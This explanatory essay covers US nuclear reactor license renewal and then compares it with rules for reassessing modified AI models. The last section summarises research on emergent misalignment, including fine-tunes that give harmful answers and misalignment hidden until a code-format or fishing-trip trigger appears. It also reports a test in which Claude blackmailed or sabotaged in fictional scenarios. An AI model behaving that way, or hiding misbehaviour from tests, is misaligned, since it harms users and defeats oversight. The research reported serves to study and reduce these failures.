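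The order could also affect the cost test. It directs the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, under which even a very small dose of radiation carries a proportionate risk. The person-rem calculation usually relies on that model because it adds together small doses to many people. If the NRC stopped counting doses below some threshold, and those doses made up half the total in the worked example, the value of the dose avoided would fall from $1.04 million to $0.52 million. Some safety improvements would then fail the test even though neither the plant nor the backfit rule had changed.

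Another part of the July proposal would extend the maximum term of a license to manufacture reactors from 15 to 40 years. According to POWER, the NRC argues that the longer term would not reduce safety because the agency could still impose new requirements if a problem emerged. That argument becomes weaker if the NRC also makes such requirements harder to impose.

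## Renewing a reactor license for another 20 years

The NRC has to justify most backfits. When a license is about to expire, the owner has to justify renewing it, because the plant must eventually close if the NRC refuses. The NRC could use that leverage to reconsider the whole plant, but it limits its safety review to the effects of aging.

Of the 94 US power reactors operating at the end of 2024, 85 had already renewed their licenses at least once, according to Judge Garcia (2026) in *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an appeals court ruling on the NRC's environmental analysis.

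### Where the 40-year term came from

Congress set the 40-year maximum in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before any commercial nuclear plant had opened, so it had no evidence of how long one would last. In its July 2026 licensing proposal, the NRC attributed the limit to "antitrust and financial reasons", according to POWER. Forty years gave a utility time to pay for a plant, and a fixed end date prevented any company from holding a federal license forever.

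Designers had to assume some lifetime for their calculations, and many of them used the 40-year license term. To decide how thick a pipe should be, for instance, an engineer might estimate how many times it would heat up and cool down in 40 years. Renewal therefore means finding those calculations and checking whether they still hold.

The NRC began a research program on aging in the 1980s. It says a technical review group concluded that owners could readily manage many kinds of aging and that these need not prevent longer operation. The agency issued its renewal rule, Part 54, in *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991).

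The original rule focused on aging "unique to license renewal", which proved hard to separate from other aging because a pipe corrodes in its 41st year much as it does in its 39th. In 1995, the NRC rewrote the rule so that renewal depends on whether the owner will manage the effects of aging, whenever they begin. In 2000, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland became the first plant to renew its license.

### Which parts the review covers

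An owner starts by listing the equipment within the scope of the rule. Under eCFR's *Requirements for Renewal of Operating Licenses for Nuclear Power Plants*, the list has three groups:

1. **Safety equipment**, which keeps the cooling water in, shuts the reactor down and keeps it shut down, or limits the release of radioactive material in an accident.
2. **Other equipment that could disable safety equipment by failing**, such as an ordinary water pipe that runs above the motor of an emergency pump.
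3. **Equipment the plant needs to comply with five particular NRC rules**, which deal with hazards such as fires and the loss of all alternating current power.

The owner then picks out the parts that are both passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its state, and a long-lived part has no scheduled replacement date. The reactor vessel, pipes, electrical cables and containment building all qualify. A pump's casing also qualifies, but its rotor doesn't because it moves. A hose that mechanics replace every five years doesn't qualify because it isn't long-lived.

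The NRC leaves moving parts out of the renewal review because their decline is easier to notice. A worn pump delivers less water in its regular test, and a separate maintenance rule already requires owners to monitor such equipment. A pipe can still carry its full flow after its wall has been thinning for 30 years, until it leaks.

For each type of passive part, engineers work out how its material will age in its surroundings. For example, carbon steel corrodes in damp soil, and cable insulation becomes brittle near a hot pipe. eCFR's *Contents of application* requires the owner to show that it will manage each effect of aging well enough for the part to keep performing its function.

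To renew a license, a reactor's owner usually handles aging parts through an aging management program. A program for buried pipe might include a protective coating, a small electric current that slows corrosion, and digging up sections of pipe for inspection. The owner also has to say how much metal loss it will accept and what it will do if inspectors find more.

The NRC publishes a catalog of acceptable versions of these programs, so owners don't have to invent their own. A separate edition covers operation from 60 to 80 years. According to the NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications*, the catalog provides the technical basis for accepting a program that is consistent with it. Reviewers can then concentrate on the exceptions, but a kind of aging that the catalog overlooks could go unmanaged at many plants.

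After renewal, a summary of the programs becomes part of the plant's safety analysis report. An owner that later wants to inspect less often must therefore consider whether the change needs a license amendment.

### Calculations that assumed 40 years

The rule deals separately with the old calculations, which it calls time-limited aging analyses. They are part of the plant's licensing basis, cover the effects of aging on equipment within scope, and depend on the length of the license. The owner can settle each in one of three ways.

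To assess metal fatigue, for example, engineers add up the damage from each cycle of heating and cooling to get a usage factor, the fraction of a part's fatigue life already used. The design limit is 1.0.

| Way to settle the analysis | Example |
|---|---|
| Show that the existing analysis is still valid | The designer allowed for 500 heating cycles. The plant has used 150 in 35 years, so it would use about 340 in 80 years. |
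| Extend the analysis to the new end date | A nozzle has a calculated usage factor of 0.6 at 40 years. At the same rate, it reaches 0.9 at 60 years. |
| Manage the aging | The same nozzle would reach 1.2 at 80 years. The owner counts the actual cycles and repairs or replaces the nozzle before it reaches 1.0. |

The third way lets the NRC renew a license even when the owner's calculation shows that a part won't last. This is sensible for a nozzle, which a plant can replace. It is more worrying for parts that nobody can replace at a reasonable cost, the most important of which is the reactor vessel.

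### A worked example: the reactor vessel

The vessel is a steel container that holds the core, with walls often more than eight inches thick. Neutrons from the core make the steel brittle by displacing its atoms. The main concern in a pressurized water reactor (the more common of the two US types) is an accident in which cold emergency water pours into the hot vessel while it is still under pressure. The inner surface would shrink faster than the rest of the wall, and the resulting stress could turn a small flaw into a long crack.

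Engineers describe brittleness with a reference temperature. Steel stretches before it breaks when it is well above this temperature but is more likely to crack suddenly below it. Neutrons raise the reference temperature, so the vessel becomes vulnerable to cracking at temperatures it could once tolerate.

Section 50.61 of the NRC's regulations sets screening limits of 270°F for plates, forgings and welds that run along the vessel, and 300°F for welds that run around it. A weld that runs along the vessel has the lower limit because the pressure inside pulls harder on a crack in that direction. The owner calculates the reference temperature as follows:

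**Reference temperature = starting value + margin + CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)**

Here *f* is the total number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimeter of the steel, in units of 10¹⁹. CF, the chemistry factor, is higher for steel with more copper and nickel. The margin allows for uncertainty in the other terms.

Suppose a weld along the vessel started with a reference temperature of −30°F, has a chemistry factor of 210°F and needs a margin of 56°F. It receives 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimeter in its first 40 years and keeps receiving them at the same rate.

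| Age of the plant | Neutron exposure, *f* | Rise from neutrons | Reference temperature | Against the 270°F limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1.0 | 210°F | 236°F | 34°F below |
| 60 years | 1.5 | 234°F | 260°F | 10°F below |
| 80 years | 2.0 | 250°F | 276°F | 6°F above |
| 80 years, with the exposure rate halved after year 60 | 1.75 | 242°F | 268°F | 2°F below |

Most of the damage comes early, with the reference temperature rising 210°F in the first 40 years and only 40°F in the next 40. The owner could renew to 60 years by extending the old analysis. To reach 80 years, it would have to make a change. The simplest is to put partly used fuel at the edge of the core so that fewer neutrons reach the vessel wall. Halving the exposure after year 60 is just enough, and starting earlier would leave more margin.

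The margin is only 2°F, but the calculation already includes 56°F for uncertainty. If the chemistry factor were 5 percent too low, the corrected last result would be 12°F higher and would fail. Owners therefore hang capsules of similar steel inside the vessel, closer to the core than the wall is. The samples age faster than the vessel, and laboratories break them to check the prediction. Owners have to spread their samples over a longer operating life than anyone planned for.

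An owner that can't stay within the limit can submit a more detailed safety analysis or use alternative limits that the NRC adopted in 2010, which require a closer examination of the welds for flaws. It could also heat the vessel to repair some of the damage. Engineers have done this at several Soviet-designed reactors but at no US commercial plant. The owner of Palisades projected that its vessel would reach the ordinary limit in 2017, although the plant's renewed license ran to 2031. In 2015, the NRC approved its use of the alternative limits.

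The vessel also has to pass a toughness test at higher temperatures, where a sample should absorb at least 50 foot-pounds of energy before it breaks. A vessel that passes the cold-shock test can still fail this one.

### The environmental review and the filing date

While engineers review aging, other NRC staff examine the environmental effects of running the plant longer. They rely on a generic environmental impact statement, which settles questions common to most plants and leaves the rest for individual review. Judge Garcia explains that the version the agency adopted in 2024 covers 80 issues and settles 59 of them for all plants. A plant may need its own study of how the warm water it releases affects fish in a particular river, but it usually doesn't need one for severe accidents, because the NRC has found their effects to be small at every plant, given how unlikely such accidents are.

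Owners must still report any significant new information they know of, even on a generic issue. An opponent who thinks a plant is unusual can ask the NRC to waive a generic finding, but must identify the special circumstances in a sworn statement.

Under eCFR's *Filing of application*, an owner can't apply more than 20 years before its current license expires. If it files a sufficient application at least five years before that date, the current license stays in force until the NRC decides. The owner of the Robinson plant in South Carolina, for example, applied with five years and four months left on its license. The NRC has sometimes granted exemptions from the five-year deadline.

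This rule protects owners from the agency's delays. The license for Indian Point Unit 2 in New York was due to end in September 2013, and the reactor ran for almost five more years before the NRC renewed the license. The rule seems fair to an owner that applied on time, but it also allows a reactor to run well past its 40th year before the NRC decides whether it should.

### Why the review stops at aging

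To renew a license, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that the owner will manage aging and keep operating the plant in line with its current licensing basis. The NRC doesn't review whether that basis is still good enough. For example, the owner of a plant with a flood wall designed in 1970 has to show that the concrete will last, but not that the wall is high enough.

The NRC justified this choice in 1991 with two principles. The first was that its ordinary regulation already keeps every operating plant acceptably safe, apart from some effects of aging in later years. The second was that owners must maintain the licensing basis after renewal just as before. The agency argues that if a wall is too low, it should be fixed now, not when the owner applies for renewal. The rule likewise requires owners to correct existing violations under the current license.

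Critics answer that this arrangement never requires anyone to look at the whole plant again. A reactor with an 80-year license may still rely on a 1960s estimate of earthquake or flood risk, amended over the years. The restriction also limits opponents in a renewal hearing, who can argue that a buried pipe will corrode, but generally not that the evacuation plan is inadequate, even if the nearby population has doubled. To require a higher flood wall, the NRC has to follow the backfit rule.

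Both sides can cite the NRC's record. After the Fukushima accident, the agency required every plant to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards, regardless of when its license expired. Many owners found that floods could be worse than their plants had been designed for. This showed that the NRC could reopen old assumptions at any time, as it had said. But it had already renewed the licenses of many of these plants without doing so, and it ordered the reassessment only after a disaster in another country.

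Continuous oversight can also miss aging. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a cavity the size of a football into the steel head of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressure. The plant was about 25 years old, so a renewal review would have come too late. The leak had continued for years under the ordinary inspections that the NRC relies on when it limits the scope of renewal.

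European Union law instead requires a reassessment of each nuclear plant's safety at least every ten years. A typical review compares the plant's condition, design, hazards, accident analysis and management with current standards. France sets no fixed end date for its reactors and uses these reviews to decide whether they may keep running and on what terms. In 2021, its regulator set conditions for 32 of the country's oldest reactors to run beyond 40 years. The conditions were meant to bring their safety closer to that of the newest design, partly by limiting the consequences if a core melted.

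The European method is better at finding outdated assumptions because it requires someone to look for them on a schedule. But it is expensive, and a regulator could put off an urgent problem until the next review. The NRC could order a similar review every ten years, but under the backfit rule it would still have to justify most of the improvements that the review identified. It might work better to have owners reassess only external hazards and the main accident assumptions when they apply for renewal, since those are the parts of the licensing basis that can become wrong even if nothing at the plant changes.

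### How well the reviews have worked

Renewal work can uncover problems. When the owner of Seabrook in New Hampshire tested the plant's concrete for its renewal application, it found a chemical reaction that makes concrete swell and crack, even though the plant was only about 20 years old. The NRC did not renew the license until 2019, after the owner had developed a way to monitor the damage.

It is harder to tell how much the NRC's own reviewers add. The agency's Inspector General audited the renewal program in 2007 and found that the process was comprehensive overall, but that staff reports often gave little support for their conclusions and sometimes repeated the owner's application word for word or nearly so.

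A reviewer who repeats an owner's wording may still have checked it. If the owner describes a pipe inspection accurately, there may be no reason to describe it differently. But the report is supposed to show why the NRC agreed, and readers of a copied paragraph, including the next reviewer 20 years later, can't tell how long an engineer spent on the question.

The biggest reversal concerned the environmental review. In December 2019, Turkey Point in Florida became the first US plant with a license to run for 80 years, and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania followed three months later. For both, NRC staff had relied on the 2013 version of the generic environmental statement. Opponents argued that this version covered only a first renewal, from 40 to 60 years. The agency's commissioners rejected this argument in 2020, then accepted it in February 2022.

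The commissioners left the new licenses in place but moved their end dates back to 60 years until the staff finished the missing analysis. The decisions also affected four plants whose applications were still under review, so 13 reactors had to wait. None had to shut down, because the earliest old end date was still several years away. The 2024 version of the statement covers one renewal beyond 60 years, and the NRC later restored the 80-year terms.

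The NRC had applied an analysis to a period the analysis didn't cover, and had then defended that decision for almost two years. The renewals would have failed even if the agency's safety reviewers had done everything right, because the problem didn't involve steel or concrete.

### The 2026 appeals court ruling

Two environmental groups, Beyond Nuclear and the Sierra Club, then challenged the 2024 statement. They argued that the NRC had not properly considered how aging parts and climate change could make severe accidents more likely. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge on July 21, 2026.

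The NRC assumed in its analysis that parts fail at a constant rate, but the groups said the rate should rise as plants age. They pointed to NRC documents from 2014 that identified gaps in what the agency knew about aging. The NRC replied that aging management and maintenance programs keep failure rates roughly constant, and that it had spent years following up on the gaps and had updated its guidance.

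At the hearing in October 2025, Judge Patricia Millett asked how a risk assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk instead of "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025). The court had raised a similar objection in 2012, when it ruled that the NRC could not dismiss the danger of leaks from spent fuel pools just by pointing to its inspection program.

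Judge Garcia wrote that this time the agency had used its programs to support an analysis and not to replace one. The NRC had also left a large margin for error. Its new estimates of the expected harm from severe accidents were on average about 120 times lower than the upper limits it had used in 1996, which it had already considered small. The agency thought that some other factors could raise the risk four or five times. Even a fivefold increase would leave the estimates 24 times below the 1996 limits, and the groups had offered no estimate of aging or climate effects anywhere near that large.

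That is a strong answer to the claim that aging would change the overall conclusion. It is less reassuring about any particular plant, because 120 is an average and some plants will have a smaller margin. The estimates also come from the same kind of risk model that assumes constant failure rates. If aging made several parts fail together, for example, the model could be wrong in a way that wouldn't show up in the average margin.

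The court had to decide only whether the NRC had explained itself reasonably, and judges give agencies a lot of deference on technical matters. In *Court says NRC doesn’t have to factor climate extremes into licensing*, Paul Gunter of Beyond Nuclear complained that the court had judged the explanation "instead of evaluating the real risks". He is right about what the court did, but evaluating the risks was the NRC's job. The NRC also has to decide plant by plant, under Part 54, whether an old reactor is safe to run for 80 years, and the court did not find that all of them are.

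### Eighty-year licenses, reviewed in a year

By May 12, 2026, the NRC's list of completed second renewals contained 23 reactors at 12 plants. The two reactors at Hatch in Georgia followed in June, bringing the total to 25 reactors at 13 plants. Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026) gives the same total in late November.

None of the 25 reactors has started its last 20 years. According to the NRC's dates, Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois will be the first, in December 2029. No US power reactor has operated for more than 60 years, so the case for running one from 60 to 80 years depends on research, samples and projections.

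The agency has also become faster at reviewing renewals. Executive Order 14300 set a 12-month limit for these reviews, which the NRC had previously scheduled for 18 months. Robinson was the first plant to finish under the new limit, and its license now runs to July 2050, according to the NRC (2026). The NRC calls Robinson's renewal review the fastest in its history.

The 12 months do not include the check that an application is complete. Robinson's owner applied on April 1, 2025, and received its renewed license on April 23, 2026, so the whole process took almost 13 months. Hatch's renewal took about as long.

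Nuclear News' *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months* (2026) compares Hatch's review time with an average of about two and a half years for earlier second renewals. But that average includes applications delayed by the 2022 reversal. The NRC's dates allow a fairer comparison.

| Second renewals | Average time from application to license |
|---|---|
| Four plants still waiting for a license when the NRC reversed itself in 2022 | 52 months |
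| Seven other plants before Robinson | 23 months |
| Robinson and Hatch | 13 months |

The real improvement, from about 23 months to 13, is still large. Some of it came from experience, since reviewers had seen most of the programs before. NRC's *License Renewal Progress* describes a tiered approach in which staff spend less time on programs that follow the agency's guidance or that they have reviewed at similar plants. The NRC also updated its guidance in July 2025 and began using artificial intelligence to streamline the written safety evaluation. For Hatch, it prepared an environmental assessment, which is normally shorter than a full impact statement like the one it wrote for Robinson.

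These are reasonable ways to save time on familiar questions. Robinson and Hatch may also have been good applications to start with. Michele Sampson, an NRC deputy director, said the one-year schedule depends on a high-quality application and good communication with the owner, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

The NRC could repeat the problem its Inspector General found in 2007. Software can quickly produce a clear summary of an owner's application even if no engineer has questioned its claims. To guard against this, the agency could record which claims its staff checked independently and how. Auditors could then compare the fast reviews with the slower ones, which they can't do from completion dates alone.

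The pace of renewals is likely to stay high. The NRC reported in May that it had renewed the licenses of 18 reactors in the past year, some of them for the first time. Those reactors have a combined output of nearly 17,000 megawatts (NRC, 2026). Owners have told the agency to expect applications for many more, and NRC staff have recommended that owners submit no more than one every three months.

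### Forty-year renewals

The licensing overhaul that the NRC proposed in July 2026 would let a renewal last up to 40 years instead of 20. It would also remove the limit on how early an owner can apply, cut some paperwork, and let owners propose their own risk-based methods for the aging review. In August, the agency expected to issue the final rule in December, but it had apparently not done so by early December.

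According to POWER, the NRC argues that experience has confirmed that owners find and fix aging problems in good time. It also points out that the original 40-year limit had no technical basis, but that doesn't show that 40 more years is the right length for a renewal. A plant starts its first 40 years with new steel and cables, whereas a 40-year second renewal could take it from 60 years to nearly 100.

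Even with neutron exposure halved after year 60, the reference temperature of the vessel in the worked example would reach 276°F at 100 years, which is above the limit. The owner would have to promise a remedy decades before it was needed, and the NRC would have to judge that promise using samples from a much younger vessel. The catalog of aging programs and the generic environmental statement cover only the first 80 years. The proposal would still require owners to address aging and environmental effects after that, so early applicants would have to do more of the work themselves.

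With a longer renewal, owners could plan expensive replacements over a longer period, and NRC staff would spend less time repeating reviews of well-understood plants. Some backfits could also be easier to justify, because the NRC could count their benefits over more years.

But renewal is the only scheduled time when the NRC examines a plant's aging as a whole, and the proposal would let 40 years pass between examinations. If the agency wants longer licenses, it could pair them with a required report on aging every ten years, covering the vessel samples, the inspection results and anything that differed from the forecast. The owner would keep the certainty of a long license, and the NRC would find out sooner if a projection was wrong.

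### A smaller role for the advisory committee

eCFR's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* requires the NRC's independent committee of experts to review and report on every renewal application. On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a direct final rule (91 FR 73647) that would end this requirement.

An agency uses a direct final rule when it expects little opposition. The rule takes effect automatically unless someone submits a significant adverse comment. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), gives December 17 as the deadline for public comments and February 1, 2027 as the date this rule would take effect. Until then, the committee's review remains mandatory.

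The NRC says the Atomic Energy Act never required the advisory committee to review renewals, and the commissioners could still ask for its advice on an unusual one. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The agency wants the committee to focus on new kinds of reactor and other new safety questions.

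That is a fair use of a small group of experts, especially when an application closely resembles 20 earlier ones. But the saving is small. The NRC estimates that each 20-year renewal takes 87.5 hours of review, about two weeks of one person's time, and $23,000 in travel. Gayed quotes this estimate, though he describes the committee as a bottleneck.

The timing also matters more than the number of hours. The NRC is shortening its reviews, using new tools to write them and considering renewals twice as long, and no US reactor has yet reached 60 years. A second group of experts is most useful while those changes are new. The commissioners could keep sending the committee every application to run beyond 80 years, and a few ordinary ones, and still save most of the time.

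## Deciding whether a changed AI model needs a new assessment

License renewal gives the NRC a fixed date for reviewing an old reactor. AI models have no such date, so a change has to trigger any new assessment. Lawmakers and developers have written several rules for deciding which changes require one, some based on the size of the change and others on its effects.

### How a released model changes

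A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a developer sets by training. People can change how a released model behaves by training the weights further or by modifying the system around the model.

| Change | Example | Alters the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Further training by the developer | An update makes the model better at writing code | Yes |
| Fine-tuning by another company | A bank trains the model on its own customer emails | Yes |
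| A new system prompt | The standing instructions before each conversation tell the model to be less cautious | No |
| New tools | The model can now send email or run programs | No |
| More computation at run time | The model works on a problem for an hour instead of a minute | No |

Developers also change the filters that screen questions and answers, and companies that build products on a model replace it with newer versions.

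New tools can matter as much as new training. A model that only writes text can describe how to break into a network, and might do it if it were able to run programs. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, says that prompts and tools leave the underlying model the same. That is technically correct, but a rule that covers only changes to the model will miss new prompts and tools.

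### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider (the company legally responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

A later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider.

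CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank paper written with input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, applies this test to a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for shop jobs. If the retailer also starts judging employees for promotion with the software, gives the software attendance records and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification.

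Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software on the past year's applications, which could make it less accurate for some groups of people. The retailer might also use the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes the results but not the code. Or the vendor might replace the language model inside the product. The Act sets no numerical threshold for deciding these cases.

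The exemption for planned changes makes the original assessment very important. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the exemption covers systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes broadly. Similarly, the vague safety analysis report at San Onofre gave Edison fewer specifics to depart from.

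The test also works poorly when systems depend on each other. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery and another to decide, based on that estimate, when to sound an alarm on the ward. The first vendor improves its estimates for elderly patients under a plan it declared in advance, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the second vendor tested its alarm system with the old estimates, so the system may now miss patients who are getting worse. The FAA's changed product rule had the same gap when Boeing made new software depend on an old sensor.

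None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review (2026).

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, usually has no conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare a modified version with. The Commission instead measures the computation used in training.

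Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that companies will cross only in exceptional circumstances.

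A company that fine-tunes a model often doesn't know how much computation the developer used. If it can't estimate the amount, it uses a third of a fixed figure instead, according to the law firm Freshfields. The figure is 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", and 10²³ for others.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), explains that anything the developer adds to its own model, before or after release, is part of that model's life cycle. A developer could therefore retrain its model heavily without legally creating a new one.

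The developer still has obligations throughout the model's life cycle. Developers of the most advanced models can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits them to updating their safety report if further training, new tools or more run-time computation materially changes the model. This commitment covers most of the changes that the one-third rule leaves out.

These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to EUbusiness.

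### California's law and the developers' own rules

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in effect since January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

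The law does not define "substantially modified", so each large developer sets its own standard and must explain it in its published safety framework. The state can penalize a developer that does not follow its framework.

Companies have used quite different triggers. Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, a model needed a full new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. It also needed one after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, so a series of small updates would eventually be reviewed.

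OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied more on the effects of a change. It covered updates that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also covered new conditions of use, such as letting customers fine-tune a model, if they meant that the earlier safety findings no longer applied. These effects are closer to what matters, but a company can notice an unexpected increase in capability only after running some tests.

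A company can also rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic has done several times, whereas a reactor owner can't change the eight criteria in 50.59.

### Approving future changes with the product

American medical device regulation has the most developed system for planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes when it first authorizes the device, so the manufacturer can later make them without applying again.

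The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve.
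3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

In February 2020, the FDA authorized Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind. The software coaches a nurse or other user in capturing ultrasound images of the heart. A plan for such software could, for example, let the manufacturer retrain it on images from more types of ultrasound machine. The plan might require the new version to help users get a usable image at least as often as the old one did, on a fixed set of test patients.

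That plan wouldn't cover a new purpose, such as diagnosing heart disease from the images, or retraining on a kind of data not described in it. If a new version failed the test, the manufacturer couldn't release it under the plan, even if the change was on the list.

This approach avoids a problem with the EU's exemption. In theory, a provider could calculate in advance how far fine-tuning might change a model's behavior, but Pacchiardi and colleagues knew of no way to do so and doubted that one would appear soon. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) later found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. That might help a company choose what to test, but it doesn't show how much could go wrong.

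A manufacturer with a change control plan doesn't need such a prediction, because it commits to a test and a passing score. This works well for software that does one task, but choosing the tests is much harder for a model that answers questions about law, medicine and programming.

### Why aviation separates frozen and learning systems

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" AI, which stops changing before approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models trained before approval but not those that learn during operation.

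The distinction follows from the rule that each airplane must match the approved design. If each airplane's software learned from its own flights, two airplanes could behave differently within weeks, and neither would match the version engineers had tested. A mechanic could no longer use the part number to confirm that an airplane had the approved software.

By this standard, most commercial language models are frozen between releases. A chatbot that remembers an earlier conversation receives different input, but its weights are the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues also don't count this as changing the model.

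Freezing a model keeps its test results valid for longer, but someone still has to decide how much to test the next version. The faulty A320 software was also frozen, and it reached thousands of airplanes as an ordinary update.

### What a small fine-tune can do

Triggers that use computation are based on the assumption that a small amount of training changes a model only slightly. Researchers have tested that assumption fairly directly since early 2025.

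Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this effect "emergent misalignment". It did not appear when they used secure code instead, so the flawed answers were responsible rather than fine-tuning in general.

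Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Training on incorrect advice in any of these areas made the model misbehave broadly, while training on correct advice did not. The effect appeared even when only a quarter of the health advice was subtly wrong, though with code about three quarters of the data had to be bad.

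The researchers also looked for an explanation inside the model and found a pattern of activity, associated with morally questionable characters, that became stronger after the bad training. Strengthening it artificially in the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehavior. This suggests that the model had already learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning made it do so more readily. If so, a few thousand examples could have a wide effect because they didn't have to teach the model anything new.

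Other researchers have since found the effect in more models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers given by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 percent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) gives rates of about 17 to 35 percent for four models. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the rate depends on the questions and how strictly researchers grade the answers.

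For a fairer comparison, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them all in the same way, on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated:

**Shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

If a model deceives users in 20 percent of cases before fine-tuning and 60 percent after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. Across the eight models, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size did not predict the shift. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had the second-highest shift, and the two newest models had the lowest.

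Qwen's result may be due more to the fine-tuning method than to the model, because the method changed fewer parts of Qwen than of the other models. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so another run might give a somewhat different figure.

Six of the eight models scored within 1.7 percentage points of their original results on ordinary tests of ability, so a company that used only those tests to trigger a new assessment would have noticed little change. The eight questions from the original experiment could also miss real changes. After training on incorrect mathematics, the models gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, although their shift on deception was 0.31.

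### Bad behavior that standard tests miss

A fine-tuned model can also pass a test and misbehave elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a company's data. With up to 90 percent insecure code in the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3 percent with 20 percent insecure code and to 25 percent with 90 percent.

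Training on recipes produced a weaker version of the same result. One in five of the training recipes was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness had not changed.

Small amounts of training can also have broad benefits. Anthropic researchers described this in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so in 22 percent of cases.

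They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in very similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) lowered it to about 1 percent.

Training on 3 million tokens of very different data, in which a user faces an ethical problem and the AI gives thoughtful advice, produced the same improvement. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader audit. Training on situations like the test had improved the test score without improving the audit results as much.

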